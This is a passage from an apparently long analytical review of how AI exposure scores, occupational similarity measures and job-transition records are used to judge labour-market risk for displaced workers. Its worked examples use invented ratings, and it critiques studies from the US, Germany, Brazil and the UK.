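Researchers who build exposure scores can defend them against the tests that follow by saying they never offered forecasts. Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs that will actually be automated", and Frank and colleagues found similar disclaimers in almost every study they reviewed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* explicitly excludes displacement, actual adoption and future wages from its definition of exposure. Lund and colleagues call the scores signals rather than forecasts, and say the 2023 set was designed to find out whether GPT-4 could do economically valuable tasks.

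This is a fair defence of the people who built the scores, but it doesn't help a government agency that uses exposure to choose whom to retrain, because the agency is in effect forecasting. Equitable Growth's policy note *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* takes the sensible middle position that exposure estimates are needed to predict what AI will do to jobs but don't determine the outcome. Whether they help at all has to be tested empirically.

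Frank and colleagues studied whether exposure scores predict unemployment, using data that earlier studies lacked. State unemployment offices record the last occupation of everyone who receives benefits. For each occupation, state and month from 2010 to 2020, the researchers calculated the "unemployment risk", the number of recipients divided by recipients plus people in work. If 500 former office workers in a state receive benefits and 9,500 people have office jobs, the risk is 5%.

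No single score explained much of the variation in unemployment risk. The best explained 10.7%, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. A statistical model that combined the scores, and could weight or drop each one, explained 29.8%. In a more demanding comparison, Frank and colleagues started with a model that included education, skills, state, year and season, which explained 57.4%. Adding the scores raised this to 75.5%, which they interpret as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

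That gain may overstate how well the scores predict. The benefit records use only about two dozen broad occupation groups, such as "construction" or "office and administrative support", and each group has the same scores in every state and month. A group's dozen scores may therefore do little more than identify it. The model could then learn that construction workers claim benefits more often than librarians, which was true long before AI. The researchers also tested the model on held-back data, but if they chose those rows at random, the same occupations would have appeared in both the fitting and test data, so the test would not rule this out.

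The study's data end in 2020, so they reflect earlier technology and contain no effect of chatbots. In the combined model, occupations with higher 2023 language-model scores had slightly lower unemployment risk when the other scores were held constant. The study still supports using several scores together, and it is the best evidence here on people who actually lost jobs.

In these data, an occupation's share of employment was only weakly correlated with its unemployment risk (−0.13), and in Nebraska the two rose together for computing jobs. A study that tracks only employment can therefore miss people who lose their jobs.

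### Payrolls since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores.

The researchers find no sign of widespread displacement across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

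Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 such workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 by 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Earlier versions of the study reported shortfalls of 13% and then 16%, but those figures were adjusted for events at each firm. On the current, simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four points, rather than the six implied by the 13% figure.

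The shortfall came from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers quit or lost exposed jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. AI-driven layoffs would have raised that rate.

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern rather than estimating a cause. They compared employment growth in the most and least exposed groups, at firms observed since 2018, with and without adjustments for other differences between the occupations. The figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the most exposed occupations had lower employment growth.

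| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | −8.0 | +1.4 | −2.9 |

Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate for young workers, and with all the adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. This could mean that employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean that AI is good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The data can't separate these explanations. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, although the researchers find the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022.

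Remote work makes surprisingly little difference here, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of it. One study measures how many young people hold a job and the other measures the junior share of new hires. The payroll data also run later, into mid-2026. If AI's effect on hiring arrived late, the payroll data would show it first, but that is a guess, and the two results are still hard to reconcile.

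Other data show the same pattern, but less strongly. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. A US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, uses industry-level government records and links higher AI exposure to fewer hires of early-career workers in most sectors. It finds that some kinds of hiring dropped suddenly when ChatGPT was released, while some shifts began around the start of the pandemic.

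The payroll study also offers a rough test of AI complementarity in the assisted sense. The researchers used Anthropic's records to separate automated from assisted use in each occupation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, occupations one standard deviation higher in automated use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Among workers aged 41 to 49, occupations one standard deviation higher in assisted use had growth about 2.4 points higher. The distinction therefore seems to add some information that a plain exposure score lacks. But the gain went to experienced workers, many of whom were presumably already in those occupations, so it doesn't show that the occupations have room for newcomers.

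### One study, two versions

Dominski and Lee's study shows how quickly findings in this field change. In the first version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, from July 2025, Dominski and Lee (2025) tried to measure how exposure changes as AI improves. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages, from older machine learning to agents that complete whole jobs on their own. A customer service representative's exposure, for example, rose from about 50% with the first chatbots to over 80% with models that reason step by step.

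They then compared changes in exposure with changes in employment and unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2024–25. Employment fell and unemployment rates rose in occupations whose exposure had risen more. Lund and colleagues report that ten more points of exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The losses were larger among workers under 30 and over 50. In June 2026 Lund and colleagues still described this as some of the first evidence that exposure, measured in this way, predicts what happens in the labour market.

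The November 2026 version, with Boes as a third author, no longer finds an overall loss of jobs. It finds about 8% fewer workers under 30 for each standard deviation increase in exposure, mostly in clerical and customer service jobs. Unemployment among these workers did not rise.

The new version uses three rating models instead of two and four stages of AI instead of five, and its survey data run to mid-2026. Comparing the headline results therefore can't show which change made the overall loss disappear. The first result was fragile because it compared two half-year periods in a survey that, as Dominski and Lee acknowledged, was not designed to represent individual occupations. The later result also fits better with the payroll data, which come from a separate source and show the same pattern of fewer young workers without general job loss.

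The survey classifies unemployed people by their most recent occupation. A secretary who loses her job counts as an unemployed secretary, but a graduate who never finds a first office job isn't counted under any office occupation. A fall in the number of young workers with no rise in unemployment is therefore what we would expect if employers were hiring fewer beginners, not if they were dismissing staff. In sixteen months, the study went from evidence that exposure predicts displacement to evidence that it predicts fewer openings for young workers.

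### Fewer entrants and displaced older workers

For a 57-year-old secretary who still has her job, these results are mildly reassuring. Exposure has so far been a poor predictor of which occupations lose older workers. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 50 and over grew only 0.9 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, before adjustments. The margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 7 points to an advantage of about 5, so a modest loss is still possible.

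The same figures are of very little use for understanding what happens to a secretary who has already lost her job. They count the people in an occupation, and that count can stay the same while some of them leave and never get back in. If her employer abolishes her post and another firm hires a different 57-year-old as a secretary, the total for their age group doesn't change.

A displaced worker also has to find an employer who is hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 at all ages and all levels of exposure, which helps people who have jobs but makes it harder for others to find one. They find an additional drop in hiring linked to exposure only among young workers, but older job seekers still face the general decline.

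A worker who changes occupation is a beginner again, whatever her age. Lambert and Schindler found that adverts asking for at most three years of relevant experience have become rarer in occupations where remote work is common. A secretary with thirty years in offices may have no experience that counts as relevant for a paralegal post, so she would compete for the same adverts as a 23-year-old.

The cause of the decline matters a great deal to her. If employers want fewer beginners because AI now does their simple drafting and checking, she is no better placed than the graduate. If employers want fewer because beginners are hard to supervise remotely, they might reasonably worry less about someone who has run an office for decades, and she could look for on-site jobs. The payroll study can't separate these explanations because it groups workers by age, not by experience in the occupation.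 If she got the paralegal job, the study would group her with lifelong paralegals aged 50 or over.

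## Measuring how similar two occupations are

Exposure scores rate one occupation at a time, so they can't show whether a secretary could become a paralegal. To judge that, researchers measure how similar the work is in the two occupations. They reason that people who move between similar jobs keep using most of what they have learned, so they should find the move easier and lose less pay.

### Turning jobs into lists of numbers

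A researcher first writes each occupation as a list of numbers, one for each task or skill. Real lists often have dozens of entries, but three are enough to show the method. The table gives invented ratings, out of 5, of each task's importance.

| Occupation | Keeping records | Client contact | Physical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Office manager | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Nursing assistant | 2 | 4 | 5 |

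The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity. It multiplies them task by task, adds up the products and divides by the "length" of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares:

similarity = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

For the secretary and the office manager, the products are 20, 20 and 1, which add up to 41. Both lists have a length of √42, so the similarity is 41 ÷ 42, or 0.98. For the secretary and the nursing assistant, the products add up to 31 and the lengths are about 6.48 and 6.71, so the similarity is 0.71.

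A similarity of 1 means that two jobs combine the tasks in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no task in common. If ratings start at 1, the similarity is never 0, because every job gets some credit for every task. For example, jobs rated (5, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 1) have a similarity of 0.41. A score of 0.71 between a secretary and a nursing assistant therefore means only that the nursing assistant's job is less similar to the secretary's than the office manager's is, not that the secretary knows 71% of it.

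The cosine similarity between secretary and office manager is 0.98 whichever job the worker starts from. Yet an office manager who becomes a secretary has probably done most of the work before, whereas a secretary who applies to be an office manager must persuade an employer that she can run the office. Cosine similarity also depends only on the proportions between ratings, so an office junior with half the secretary's ratings, (2.5, 2, 0.5), would have a similarity of 1 with her. Some researchers instead use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. By this measure, the secretary is 3.2 from the office junior and only 1.4 from the office manager, but the distance is still the same in both directions.

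The calculation leaves out licences and pay. In *Confused about Careers?*, Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025) sorted the possible moves between American occupations into fifteen groups by the distance between their O*NET profiles. They point out that similar tasks don't always make a switch easy. The nearest group, for example, includes nurses becoming physicians, which takes years of medical school.

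The result also depends on which ratings go into the list. O*NET rates skills both for importance, from 1 to 5, and for the level a job requires, from 0 to 7. Client contact may be almost as important to a secretary as to an office manager, but the secretary may mostly take messages while the manager settles disputes. If the level ratings are (4, 2, 1) for the secretary and (3, 5, 1) for the manager, using them instead of the importance ratings lowers the similarity from 0.98 to 0.85. Some researchers multiply the two ratings, a workable but arbitrary compromise.

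Other lists record only whether a job uses a skill. *The Structure of Occupational Mobility in France* (2024) uses a list of this kind from France's official job classification. If every rating of 3 or more in the example becomes a yes and the rest become a no, the secretary and the office manager are identical, and the secretary's similarity to the nursing assistant falls to 0.5. In the French data, childcare workers have a lot in common with other occupations on average, while tax and customs controllers have little. But a yes-or-no list can't show how well a childcare worker would do in those other jobs.

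### Past moves, task surveys and job adverts

One of the oldest approaches uses job moves instead of ratings. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) recounts that in the 1980s the economist Shaw assumed people move most often between occupations whose skills transfer well, and used those moves to infer how transferable the skills were. Two occupations count as close if they exchange workers with the same set of other occupations.

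A measure built from observed job moves reflects barriers such as licences, because few secretaries become nurses, but it also reflects everything else that influences moves. If hospitals stop hiring, nursing will look more distant from other jobs even though the work hasn't changed. Shop and kitchen jobs may look alike mainly because people leave both quickly. Predicting moves is also a poor test of the measure, because it is built from them.

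Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human Capital Specificity*, used job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, to score jobs on four basic skills. They then measured how much the mix of skills changed when displaced American workers took new jobs. Wage losses followed these changes more closely than changes in occupation or industry code. So a legal secretary who becomes a medical secretary changes her six-digit occupation code, but she should lose little pay if her skills are what matter.

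*How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) measures the distance between occupations in Germany using surveys that each asked 30,000 employees which of 19 tasks they did, such as repairing, selling or teaching. The paper describes each occupation by the share of its workers who do each task. For example, 88% of bakers make or install things and 34% teach or train others. The distance between two occupations is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their task shares. The average distance is 0.24, and the range is from 0.002, between paper processing and printing, to about 0.93, between banking and unskilled construction work.

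Gathmann and Schönberg treat this distance as the share of a worker's experience that doesn't transfer to the new job. In the simplest version of their rule, a secretary with 20 years of experience would bring the equivalent of 19.5 years to the office manager's job and about 14 to the nursing assistant's. Fourteen years seems far too high, and it comes from treating cosine similarity as a percentage. Gathmann and Schönberg reduce the problem by rescaling the distance so that a worker who makes the most distant move in their data keeps none of her experience.

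All of these distances are the same for a promotion and a demotion. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023), in *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*, replaced the single distance with two numbers. Skill shortage is what a worker would have to learn for the new job, and skill redundancy is what she already knows but would no longer use. They condensed 46 questions from a survey of 20,000 German employees into five broad skills, partly because a long raw list counts near-identical tasks twice. They then estimated how many years of schooling and training go with each extra unit of a skill, so that both numbers come out in years:

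shortage = Σ years per unit × extra units the new job needs

redundancy = Σ years per unit × units the new job leaves unused

Suppose a point of record-keeping takes 0.3 years to learn, a point of client contact 0.5 years and a point of physical care 0.1 years. These weights are invented too. A secretary who becomes a nursing assistant needs four more points of physical care (0.4 years) and leaves three points of record-keeping unused (0.9 years).

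| Move | Cosine similarity | Shortage (years) | Redundancy (years) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary to office manager | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Lateral |
| Office manager to secretary | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Lateral |
| Secretary to nursing assistant | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Downskilling |
| Nursing assistant to secretary | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Upskilling |

The medians in the German data, 0.7 years of shortage and 0.6 years of redundancy, divide moves into four types. A move is upskilling if only the shortage is above its median, downskilling if only the redundancy is, reskilling if both are, and lateral if neither is. In the German records, the most common upskilling move is from salesperson to office clerk, and the most common downskilling move is the reverse.

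The weights are also imperfect because they come from the average schooling of people who already hold the jobs. If employers ask for a diploma out of habit, the skills in that job will look slower to learn than they are, although a worker who applies to such an employer still needs the diploma.

Surveys go out of date, so some researchers now take skills from job adverts. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract skills from about 10,000 Egyptian jobs and merged different names for the same skill. This combined "Excel" with "Advanced Excel", which removes differences in skill level like those between an assistant and a specialist.

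The Egyptian study then counts a move as viable if the two jobs share enough skills, and its results depend heavily on how it defines "enough". This table shows the share of 2,089 high-risk jobs with at least one viable move under each rule.

| Minimum shared skills | Minimum overlap | High-risk jobs with a viable move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 30% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 11.7% |

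Depending on the rule, between 39% and 88% of these jobs offer no feasible transition. The paper justifies its minimum of three shared skills with OECD data, according to which moves with fewer take at least 18 months of retraining. This supports setting some minimum, but it doesn't establish whether the minimum should be three or five, or how much the skills must overlap.

Another recent method doesn't need a list of skills. A language model converts each whole job description into several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers then compare two occupations by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which compares job posts with applicants' proposals, explains how this differs from older ways of comparing texts. Counting shared words works best when two texts use the same wording. Averaging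 the embeddings of single words also picks up related words. Embedding whole sentences can distinguish someone who "led" a design project from someone who "assisted" on one.

That might help distinguish a manager from her assistant, but similar text does not always mean similar work. *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies* (2025) reports that plain cosine similarity between embeddings fails to capture people's judgement of what counts as the same occupation. The paper instead trains a classifier on labels from a language model that imitated a personnel expert. This may well improve the groupings, but the result then depends on how well the model imitates the expert.

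### Do people move to similar jobs?

Gathmann and Schönberg tested their distance measure on the careers of German men between 1975 and 2001. The men's moves between occupations were much shorter than they would have been if each occupation had attracted job changers in proportion to its size. Moves also got shorter as careers went on. Ten years of work shortened them by 0.16, or about 70% of a standard deviation, among university graduates, but by only 0.03 among men with vocational training. Men who went through unemployment made longer moves than those who went straight to a new job, though the patterns were otherwise similar.

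The French study clusters occupations that mostly exchange workers with one another. It finds that people who leave a cluster tend to come from occupations whose skills resemble those used outside it.

These results show that similarity matters, but random moves are an easy benchmark to beat. As with exposure scores, a measure used to assess a displaced secretary's options must be able to distinguish one desk job from another. Here, that means distinguishing near moves from very near ones.

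Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues found that survey coders' mistakes do this better than O*NET. In the US government's household survey, people describe their work in a few words and a coder assigns an occupation. Coders often choose the wrong one, which also makes people appear to change jobs when they haven't. When they do, they tend to choose an occupation that sounds like the right one. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues estimated how often coders confuse each pair of occupations, using a 1994 change in the survey. After it, coders stopped assigning a new code every month to people who reported no change of employer or duties. They then defined

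distance = −log(average of the two error rates)

The average covers mistakes in both directions. Among broad groups, coders record 3.5% of administrative workers as managers and 4.3% of managers as administrative workers, so the average is 3.9% and the distance is 3.2 (using natural logarithms). Between administrative and service workers, the error rates are 0.9% and 1.1%, so the distance is 4.6. By this measure, administrative work is closer to management than to service work, which fits the invented ratings above.

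The researchers compared this distance with one based on O*NET, using data on Americans who changed occupation after being unemployed. Among the very closest pairs of occupations, the error-based distance captured nearly twice as many actual moves as the O*NET distance. One possible reason is that O*NET's rating scales are too coarse to separate "very close" from "extremely close". Another is that people who describe their job in a sentence mention what matters most, whereas O*NET rates 120 things and researchers must decide how to weigh them.

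The new measure can't rank the roughly 40% of possible occupation pairs that coders never confuse, and about 12% of real moves are between such pairs. O*NET is probably the better guide for these distant pairs. A secretary considering leaving office work altogether would need the O*NET distance, while one choosing between clerical jobs would need the new measure.

The comparison also risks being circular, because coding mistakes create false moves between the same pairs of occupations that the measure treats as close. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues removed the estimated false moves before running the comparison. They argue that random errors in their estimates would make the new measure look worse, which seems right. But a systematic error could make it look better than it is. They estimated the error rates mainly from people who stayed in the same job, and assumed that the rates depend only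 on the occupation. If coders make more mistakes with people who have just been unemployed, some false moves would remain.

### What a longer move costs

Similarity should also predict how much pay people lose. Gathmann and Schönberg estimate the wage loss of a German university graduate who loses his job after ten years in an occupation. His wage falls by 12.3% if he moves to a similar occupation, at the 10th percentile of the distances people move, and by 30.1% if he has to move to a distant one, at the 90th percentile. They calculated both figures from a wage model estimated on men whose workplaces had closed. They consider the losses lower bounds because the model leaves out the loss of a job that happened to suit him.

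Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) also found, using the Displaced Worker Survey from 2004 to 2010, that displaced American workers lost less in earnings when their new occupations were similar to their old ones. Each further increase in similarity helped less, so a worker gains more by avoiding a very different occupation than by finding a nearly identical one.

According to Manning and Aguirre, a later study by the same two economists found that ten percentage points more transferability was associated with smaller earnings losses. The losses were about 1% smaller when the study used a measure built from past moves, like Shaw's, and 3% to 4% smaller when it compared O*NET ratings of knowledge, skills and abilities. Ten points is a much larger difference on the move-based measure. Most pairs of occupations score below 10% on it, so ten points would cover almost the whole range between different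 occupations. On the O*NET measure, the average pair scores 58%, and ten points is a modest step.

Neffke and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. They followed 12,160 German workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed, and matched each one to a similar worker who hadn't been displaced. About a quarter of the displaced workers changed occupation straight away, compared with fewer than 3% of the matched workers.

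The workers who stayed in their occupation earned on average 8.7% less over the next fifteen years than before the closure. Those who moved to more demanding jobs (upskilling) lost 8.9%, but within seven years they caught up with what they would otherwise have earned. Those who moved to less demanding jobs (downskilling) lost 22.4% and still hadn't caught up after fifteen years. These differences come from daily pay, since the groups worked about the same number of days.

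A symmetric distance would miss this because it gives the same score to a clerk who becomes a salesperson and a salesperson who becomes a clerk. It would also wrongly predict that lateral movers lost little, since their new jobs were the most similar to their old ones, and that reskillers lost the most, since their jobs changed in both directions. Lateral movers' earnings fell by 45% in the first year, compared with 33.5% for reskillers, and reskillers did no worse over the longer run.

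This evidence doesn't show that displaced workers should simply aim higher. Neffke and colleagues reweighted the groups so that they resembled one another before displacement, and most of the differences remained. They conclude that the kind of move matters more than the kind of worker. But reweighting balances only the characteristics in the social security records. Those records don't include what an employer learned about a salesperson by interviewing her, and perhaps talking to her old boss, before hiring her as an office clerk. Some upskillers also went back to college, and the share with a degree rose from 6.2% to 9% within three years.

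The workers studied also differ from the 57-year-old secretary. The sample includes no one over 55, and about two thirds of the displaced workers came from East Germany, where many closures followed reunification. Gathmann and Schönberg's figures cover only men. Neither study directly shows what happens to an older woman who loses an office job in a small American city.

American data on the size of wage changes support Neffke and colleagues on one point, that leaving an occupation is costly even when the move is short. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues studied hourly-paid workers who found a new job after unemployment. Hourly pay changed by an average of about 14%, up or down, for those who returned to the same occupation. For those who changed occupation, it changed by about 23% for the shortest moves on the O*NET distance and 28% for the longest. Most of the difference therefore comes from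 changing occupation at all, rather than from how far people move.

Part of this gap may exist because O*NET is poor at identifying the nearest jobs. When Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues used coders' mistakes to identify the nearest 5% of moves, the average pay change for those moves was 3.4 points smaller, but still clearly larger than for people who kept their occupation. These figures mix gains and losses. The average loss for a short move was only about 2.4%, so many people who made one ended up better paid.

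### Whether an employer would hire her

All of these estimates of lost pay compare people who found a new job. A worker whom nobody hires has no new occupation to compare with her old one, so she is missing from these tests of whether similarity protects workers. The tests measure how much pay people lose when they move, but not how likely they are to move.

Similarity scores also use the tasks of a worker's old job to represent what she can offer, but AI may change what those tasks are worth. If software takes over record-keeping in all three invented jobs, only client contact and physical care remain. The secretary's similarity to the nursing assistant then rises from 0.71 to 0.80, although she has learned nothing about caring for patients. If the researcher leaves record-keeping in the list, the score includes a skill that employers may no longer pay for.

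Similarity also doesn't measure how many posts are available. An office with three secretaries usually has one manager, so the manager's job, with a similarity of 0.98, may have room for only one of them, and only when the manager leaves. Manning and Aguirre partly address this by giving more weight to similar occupations that BLS expects to grow, before averaging the result into an index of workers' capacity to adapt. But growth in an occupation doesn't mean that its employers will hire people from outside it.

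Employers sometimes hire people from quite different occupations. The most common reskilling move in the German data is from office clerk to social worker, which leaves many old skills unused and requires many new ones. Employers may also turn down someone whose old job was nearly identical to the new one. A law firm may prefer a certified paralegal to a secretary who has managed files for decades, or decide that a 57-year-old will retire too soon to be worth training. Occupational task profiles don't include a worker's certification or age.

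## What records of job changes show

Records of past job changes, unlike task profiles, reflect employers' decisions, because an employer accepted each person who moved. Researchers use these records to estimate where displaced workers might go. They first have to establish who changed occupation, and two common ways of measuring this produce results that differ almost tenfold.

### Recall questions, linked interviews and registers

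Most American evidence on job changes comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), whose interviewers contact a household for four months in a row, stop for eight, and return for four more. Researchers can use this schedule to measure job changes over a year in two ways.

Survey data can be used to measure occupation changes in two ways. One is to link two interviews with the same person held a year apart. Each time, a coder assigns an occupation without referring to last year's code. The other is to use a question, asked every March, about which job the person held longest in the previous calendar year. If the person reports the same employer and duties as now, the old job automatically gets the current job's code.

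In *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*, vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2020) found that, for 2018, the share of workers who had changed occupation within a year was 2% to 5% when measured with recall questions and 23% to 45% when measured with linked interviews.

Linked interviews overstate mobility because people describe the same job differently from one year to the next, and coders interpret the same description differently. Vom Lehn and colleagues give the example of an academic economist, who writes papers, teaches and does some administration. A coder could reasonably choose economist, college teacher, technical writer or education administrator. Recall questions tend to understate mobility, because people forget job changes or don't think of a gradual change in their duties as a change of job.

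Vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2022) estimated the true mobility rate by using both recall answers and linked interviews for the same people, assuming that coders' mistakes are unrelated to respondents' lapses of memory. Their published estimate is 2 to 3 percentage points above the recall figure, or 60% to 70% higher. The trend since the 1990s also depends on the method. Mobility falls in the recall answers and the corrected series but rises in the linked interviews.

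Miscoding can also reverse a finding. An earlier study used linked interviews and found that workers who left trade-exposed occupations lost 12% to 17% of their pay. When vom Lehn and colleagues corrected for miscoding, the loss became a substantial gain, though they doubt that this gain reflects the effect of being displaced by trade.

The two methods also cover different people. The CPS samples addresses, so a displaced secretary who moves to another city for work drops out of the linked interviews, whereas the recall question includes her. But Kambourov and Manovskii (2012) found substantial noise in the March recall answers about occupation.

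Administrative registers don't rely on interviews. The German studies of displaced workers used social security records, which follow people for many years, and Denmark has wage records that match workers with employers. American administrative records often leave out occupation, which is one reason researchers there rely on the CPS. Online résumés, such as LinkedIn profiles, cover whole careers and list skills as well as jobs, but they include only people who keep a profile, and those people decide what goes in it.

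### Building a transition matrix

To build a transition matrix, a researcher takes everyone whose earlier and later occupations are known, leaves out those who stayed in the same occupation, and counts how many moved from each occupation to each of the others. She then divides each count by the total number who left the same occupation.

Suppose 1,000 people were secretaries a year ago and 900 still are. The table shows where the other 100 appear in the records. The numbers are invented.

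| Occupation now | People recorded | Share of moves | Share if 30 "managers" are miscoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | 60 | 60% | 43% |
| Sales clerk | 25 | 25% | 36% |
| Nursing assistant | 15 | 15% | 21% |

The last column matters because coders mistakenly record about 3.5% of administrative workers as managers, according to the estimates by Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues described earlier. In a group of this size, that could produce about 30 promotions that never happened. Miscoding therefore distorts which jobs workers seem to move to, as well as how many workers seem to move. The false moves are mostly between similar jobs, which makes those jobs look easier to reach than they are.

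A matrix also requires data on many people. With 450 occupations there are about 200,000 possible moves, so even a sample of 24,000 job changers would leave at least 88% of the cells empty. An empty cell may mean that the move is impossible or that nobody in the sample happened to make it. Researchers usually merge occupations into broad groups to get around this, which hides the differences between clerical jobs.

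### Removing moves that never happened

Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues estimated how often coders assign workers to the wrong occupation, and used those estimates to correct the records. Even with only 13 occupational groups, coders chose the wrong one about 10% of the time. They correctly placed 94% of service workers, 91% of administrative workers and 79% of labourers. Because an error can occur in either of two interviews, about 20% of people who stayed in their occupation appear to have left it.

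The correction works backwards from the recorded moves. Suppose there are only two occupations, of equal size, and coders choose the wrong one 10% of the time. Someone who stayed appears to have moved if exactly one of her two codes is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Someone who really moved appears to have done so 82% of the time. If 5% of workers really moved, the survey records

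0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 82% = 21.2%

A researcher who knows the error rate can recover the true figure:

(21.2 − 18) ÷ (82 − 18) = 5%

With hundreds of occupations, the same calculation uses matrices:

true moves = (Γᵀ)⁻¹ × recorded moves × Γ⁻¹

Here Γ is the table of error rates. Each row gives the chances that a worker who is really in one occupation receives each possible code.

In data from 1983 and 1987, this correction reduced the measured share of workers with a different occupation a year later from about 45% to just over 20%. More than three quarters of those changes were among people who had been with the same employer for over a year.

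That is still roughly three times the average rate of 5% to 8% that vom Lehn and colleagues' figures imply for 1981 to 2018. Mobility fell over the period, so the different dates explain part of the gap. The corrections are also very sensitive to the assumed error rate. In the example with two occupations, the same 21.2% would mean that 7.2% of workers had really moved if coders were wrong 9% of the time instead of 10%, and 2.7% if they were wrong 11% of the time. Earlier work by Kambourov and Manovskii on a different survey found a rate of about 20%, which supports the higher figure, but the true rate remains uncertain.

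The uncertainty is smaller for people who changed employers, whose situation is closer to that of a displaced worker. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues' correction reduced the share who changed occupation from about 60% to 45% among people who went straight from one employer to another, and from nearly two thirds to about 55% among people hired from unemployment. The corrected American patterns for direct job changers also match Danish wage records well. After the correction, more than half of people hired from unemployment still seem to change occupation, although the occupations are narrowly defined and many of the changes are small.

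### Brazil and the UK: from paralegal to judge

Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, used job records to find out how often people move from work that AI may replace to work that it may support. They combined the exposure scores of Felten and colleagues with the IMF's complementarity index to sort occupations into three groups:

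- Low exposure, such as ballet dancers.
- High exposure and low complementarity, such as paralegals.
- High exposure and high complementarity, such as judges.

By this classification, a secretary who becomes a paralegal has moved from one vulnerable job to another, even though she earns more.

The data come from British and Brazilian labour force surveys, which interview the same households for five consecutive quarters. They cover 2010 to 2019 in the UK and 2012 to 2019 in Brazil, before generative AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues say that past job changes may not predict what people will do when AI changes the economy, and they put more weight on comparisons between groups than on the absolute numbers.

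Among Brazilian college graduates who left a low-complementarity, exposed occupation for a different one, about 40% moved to a high-complementarity job, 10% to a low-exposure job, and the other half to another low-complementarity, exposed job. The pattern was similar among British graduates. Workers without degrees were more likely to move to low-exposure jobs, especially in Brazil, where this was true even of those who had finished high school.

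In a regression for Brazil, graduates were 11.4 percentage points more likely in a given quarter to switch into a high-complementarity occupation than people with a middle school education or less, after adjusting for age, sex, region and the type of job they held. Cazzaniga and colleagues report 2.26 points for the UK, but readers can't check this figure because the table of British results repeats the Brazilian numbers.

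The Brazilian regression explains only 8% of the variation in who made such a switch. A figure this low is normal for models of whether somebody moves, and doesn't mean that education is unimportant. But it is too low for a government agency to use these characteristics to predict with any confidence which individuals would switch.

Workers usually move early in their careers. Among graduates, the share in low-complementarity, exposed jobs falls steeply until about the age of 40, while the share in high-complementarity jobs rises. Both shares change much less after that. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that some of the vulnerable jobs lead to better ones, so if AI removes them, young graduates may find it harder to move up. However, they compared people of different ages during the same few years, and the older people may have had different careers from the start.

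For a 57-year-old secretary without a degree, neither pattern is encouraging. The regression results are slightly better for her age group, with Brazilians aged 45 to 59 about 4 points more likely than under-25s to switch into a high-complementarity occupation. But this includes people who moved from one such occupation to another, and many people of that age already worked in one.

The researchers also estimated how hourly pay changed over a year. The table gives their estimates as percentages. The first two rows compare people who switched occupations with people who stayed in an exposed, low-complementarity occupation. The third row shows the additional effect of having been unemployed between jobs.

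| Move | Brazil | UK |
|---|---|---|
| To a high-complementarity, exposed job | +6.8% | +1.3% |
| To a low-exposure job | −1.3% | −0.1% |
| Through unemployment | −2.7% | −10.8% |

In Brazil, the gain from moving to a high-complementarity job was larger than the penalty for having been unemployed. In the UK, the penalty was about eight times the gain, though the sample was too small to measure the gain precisely. A British worker who lost her job and found a high-complementarity one would therefore probably still be worse off than if she had kept her old job.

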